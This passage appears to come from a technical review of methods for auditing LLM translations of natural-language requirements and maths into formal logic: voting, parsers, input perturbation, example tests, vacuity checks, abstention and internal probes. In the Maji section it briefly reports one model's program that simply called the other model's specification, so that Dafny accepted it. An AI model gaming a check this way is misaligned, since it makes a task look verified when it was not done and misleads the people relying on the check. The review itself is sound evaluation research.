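A system can also translate the same text several times and have a solver check whether the results are equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates each requirement five times and flags the requirement if the translations differ. A difference can come from ambiguity in the text rather than an error by the model. For example, "Every student read a book", a sentence from Clark and Katz, can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one.

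If three translators each have an independent 20% chance of error, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three translations are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority agrees on a wrong translation at most 10.4% of the time. The rate is lower if wrong translations often differ. If all three always share the same misreading, they are all wrong together 20% of the time, and voting doesn't reduce the error rate.

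Real systems are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three share a misreading, and otherwise each has an independent 11.1% chance of error, so that each still errs 20% of the time. The table assumes the worst case, in which wrong translations always match:

| Errors | Wrong majority | All three agree | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 52.0% | 1.5% |
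| Half shared | 13.1% | 73.3% | 13.8% |
| All shared | 20.0% | 100% | 20.0% |

Shared errors make the translators agree more often but make their agreement less trustworthy. Adding translators removes only the independent errors, so the wrong-majority rate in the middle row cannot fall below 10%. Unfamiliar formats probably increase the share of errors that translators have in common, because all the models have learned the same familiar readings, such as 15 + 26 = 41. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems, combines translations by two models with expert review but still warns that shared misinterpretations may remain.

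Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested how often two models agree on the rules for entering a clinical trial, such as age limits. One model wrote the rules as a Dafny specification, the other wrote a program, and Dafny checked whether the program matched the specification. In the first version of the test, both models received the same list of facts that a system had extracted from the text. The program matched the specification in 50 of 52 cases, but neither model had read the original text, so their agreement was no evidence of a correct reading.

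Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, each reading the text separately, agreed on 59.3% of 91 documents and contradicted each other on 26.4%. A newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, agreed on only 34.4%. The prompts caused some of this disagreement, because one asked for a literal reading and the other for the clinical intent. The experiment had no reference answers, so it can't show how often the agreed version was right.

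In one case, a weaker model's program called the other model's specification instead of working out the rules from the text. Dafny accepted the program because the specification matches itself.

A checker that reads the input in a different way from the model should be less likely to make the same errors. Clark and Katz use a parser based on a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. The parser derives the possible readings of a sentence by fixed rules, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. This system made no errors on 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a wrong formula. The best of the small language models they tried as judges accepted 98.8% of the right formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones.

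The parser can allow a reading that few people would intend. On formulas written by models, the system treated sentences of the form "Some birds do not fly" as possibly meaning that no bird flies. It also handles only fairly simple English, and the researchers had to write rules for each benchmark's way of naming things. Someone would have to write similar rules for a company's own notation.

### Changing the input in a known way

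Sometimes a tester who doesn't know the right answer still knows how a change should affect it. Here is what happens if a model ignores the base in 15 + 26:

| Request | Right answer | Model's answer | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 + 26 in base 9 | 42 | 41 | – |
| 26 + 15 in base 9 | 42 | 41 | No, the answer should stay the same and does |
| 15 + 26 in base 8 | 43 | 41 | Yes, the answer should change and doesn't |

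The last digits, 5 and 6, add up to 11 in decimal, so the sum must end in 2 in base 9 and in 3 in base 8. The tester needs only this fact, but working it out still takes some understanding of the notation.

A tester can similarly check for misreading by replacing familiar words with invented ones. A model may drop the "not" when translating the earlier premise "If a person leaves late, they will not miss their train", because leaving late is usually associated with missing trains. The tester can change the premise to "If a person glims, they will not dax", and its formula should match the original except for the names. If the "not" appears only in the new formula, the association between leaving late and missing trains probably affected the first translation.

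Models that check translations can fail this kind of test too. Amster and colleagues found that a single model given the list of harmless rewrites accepted 70% to 92% of the correct original statements, depending on the language, but 64% to 82% of the rewrites that kept their meaning. Back-translation reduced this gap, accepting 78% to 95% of the originals and 77% to 90% of the rewrites.

The method misses a mistake if the output still changes as expected when the input changes. For example, a model that always rounds down will still do so when the names change. Zhou and colleagues changed the numbers in their experiments and showed that models often fail the same way in every variant.

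### Testing a specification on examples

People can check a specification by trying it on cases where they know the right verdict. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, translated an airline's rules into constraints for a solver, which then blocked any action that broke them. An automatic tool produced about 600 lines, and a language model judged that these covered about 95% of the policy. But one rule said only that a customer may cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours. Leaving aside other grounds for cancelling, two examples expose the problem:

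| Booking made | Should the system allow cancellation? | Rule as translated | Rule with "only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours ago | Yes | Allows it | Allows it |
| 3 days ago | No | Allows it, because nothing forbids it | Blocks it |

A test using only the first example would have missed the error. The researchers found it by running the benchmark's tasks and then corrected the rules by hand. With the corrected rules, invalid actions fell from about half of all data-changing actions to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct changes.

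Examples of outputs that a specification should reject would also expose weak postconditions, like those for the maximum of a list. Amster and colleagues point out that an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only increasing order, so a useful test is whether the specification rejects the output [] for the input [3, 1, 2].

A model that misread the request may repeat the misreading in the examples it writes. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) proposes taking tests from existing software where possible and letting the user review them. Automatically altered programs or specifications are less useful for detecting a misreading. Maji generated versions with shifted limits or reversed comparisons, and all 54 specifications on which the two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed passed the test by rejecting every altered version. Passing shows that a specification distinguishes an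 age limit of 18 from one of 19, but not that the limit in the text is 18.

For mathematical statements, a program can often generate the examples. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) sample numbers and compute both sides of an equation or inequality that a model has written in Lean. On a set of graduate-level problems, this check flagged 41 statements labelled correct in the dataset, and experts found defects in all 41.

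Most of these defects were already in the original text. One problem claimed in effect that a single constant C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small z. At z = 0.01, C must be at least 100, and at z = 0.001 it must be at least 1,000, so no constant works. The Lean version accurately translated this false claim, so back-translation and the language-model judges accepted it. The numerical check can't evaluate many limits and infinite sums, and it can miss an error that affects only a few isolated values.

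### Looking for contradictory or empty statements

Solvers can test for vacuous statements, such as the earlier theorem about 3ˣ = 5, without the original text. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* uses a solver to check whether each requirement's condition can ever be true. If a rule applies only when a temperature is both above 90 and below 80, no behaviour can break it.

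Mei and Douglas found a less obvious contradiction while translating a mathematical reference work into Lean. The original takes the zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral in one quarter of the plane and lists them by distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumed a list of all these zeros in order from left to right. But some of them lie arbitrarily close to the left edge, so none can come first, just as there is no smallest positive fraction. No list could meet these assumptions, so the theorem was vacuous.

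The back-translation check rated this statement faithful, as did every other method in the comparison, and the proof compiled. A mechanical test on the finished proof exposed the problem. The test replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

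The researchers combined this test with the numerical check and two language-model checks, one of them by back-translation. A statement had to pass all the checks that applied to it. Here are the results beside those of GPT-5.5 as a single judge:

| Statements | Wrong among accepted, combined | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Right ones flagged, combined | Right ones flagged, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
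| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combination let fewer wrong statements through but flagged many more correct ones, which someone then has to review. Some of the flags counted as false alarms were right, because some defective statements in the graduate set were labeled "correct". The placeholder test needs a finished proof, so it couldn't run on the graduate and undergraduate sets. A simpler test for trivial proofs replaced it there.

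Most misreadings don't produce a contradiction. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) translated requirements into a logic of events over time. Of the resulting formulas, 86% were satisfiable, meaning some sequence of events could make them true, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. For example, a formula with the wrong deadline is usually just as consistent as one with the right one.

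### Systems that certify or decline

Some systems use such checks to decide whether to answer at all, giving up coverage for higher precision.

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) have a model rewrite an answer as a series of small steps, each with a stated reason. Other models check the steps, and the system delivers the answer only if every step passes. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* tests this design with smaller open models on GPQA's science questions. In a different system, Clark and Katz pass a logic problem to a solver only if their parser has confirmed the translation of every sentence.

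| System and problems | Coverage | Precision | Precision without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria, expert questions | 56.8% | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| Same design with open models, GPQA | 35.0% | 87.6% | 56.3% |
| FOL-Proof, ProofWriter | 25.5% | 100% | 85.2% |
| FOL-Proof, RuleTaker | 70.2% | 100% | 88.4% |
| FOL-Proof, PrOntoQA | 56.7% | 100% | 98.6% |

FOL-Proof had perfect precision, but all three of its problem sets use simple, regular English. Its coverage is low partly because it leaves a problem unanswered if even one sentence is unconfirmed. If each sentence independently had a 90% chance of being confirmed, the system would answer about 35% of problems with ten sentences.

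Declining also discards right answers. Theoria declined 80 of 185 questions, and the original answer was right for 58 of them. A simpler method, in which a single model scores its confidence in each answer, was equally precise. When it delivered as many answers as Theoria, 92.4% or 93.3% were right, depending on the model. Theoria's advantage is that a person can inspect its steps.

Checking the steps doesn't necessarily reveal a misread question. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that if "at most" is misread as "at least" in the first step, every later step can still be valid. Their system uses a language model to compare the starting point with the question, but the model can miss the difference.

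With the open models, checking a GPQA question took about 116,000 tokens on average, including the text the models read, compared with about 6,000 for a single answer. Voting with eight answers per question, and delivering an answer only when enough of them agreed, took about as many output tokens as the checking system. At the same coverage, its precision was 82.9%, which is 4.8 points lower than the checking system's, a difference that could easily be chance. Voting with 30 answers used 57% more tokens than the checking system and reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage.

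A system also sometimes refuses without having judged the answer. In a separate run, 52 of 88 completed questions ended without any model checking the argument, because the system had failed to put it into the required form. An unfamiliar format could easily make such failures more common.

### Signals inside the model

Further checks would take less compute if the model's internal state indicated which outputs needed them. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested this with two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then gave a one-word verdict on whether they were correct. The researchers ran tests to find out which programs worked.

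The simplest signal was the probability the model gave to the answer "Yes". Another was a probe, a small statistical classifier trained to recognise correct programs from the model's internal values. A third used a probe limited to the internal values that control the verdict. It was based on the method Huang, Tao and colleagues had used in their study of currency signs and other changes.

The table shows how well each signal separated working programs from faulty ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every working program ranked above every faulty one. "New language" means the researchers trained the probe on programs in one of three languages (Python, C++ and Java) and tested it on programs in another.

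| Signal | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Limited probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

In the language they were trained on, the probes were clearly better than the probability of "Yes", which needs no training on labelled examples. In a new language, gpt-oss's ordinary probe lost all of that advantage, while Qwen's probes kept part of theirs.

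The researchers also trained probes to predict whether the model's verdict was right, which a system could use to decide when to trust the model as a checker. For Qwen, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.761 to 0.668 in a new language, while the limited probe's fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. The ordinary probe's score fell more when the kind of programming task changed. It dropped from 0.699 to 0.480 when the researchers trained the probe on algorithm puzzles and tested it on practical tasks that use software libraries.

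Even the better scores overstate how well these signals find a particular faulty program, because they come partly from recognising problems the model tends to get wrong. When the researchers compared only programs for the same problem in a new language, the scores for program correctness fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. A system could still use the signals to pick out requests that need a check that takes more computation. But Python, C++ and Java are very common in training data, and a probe may lose more accuracy on a rarer language such as Befunge-98.
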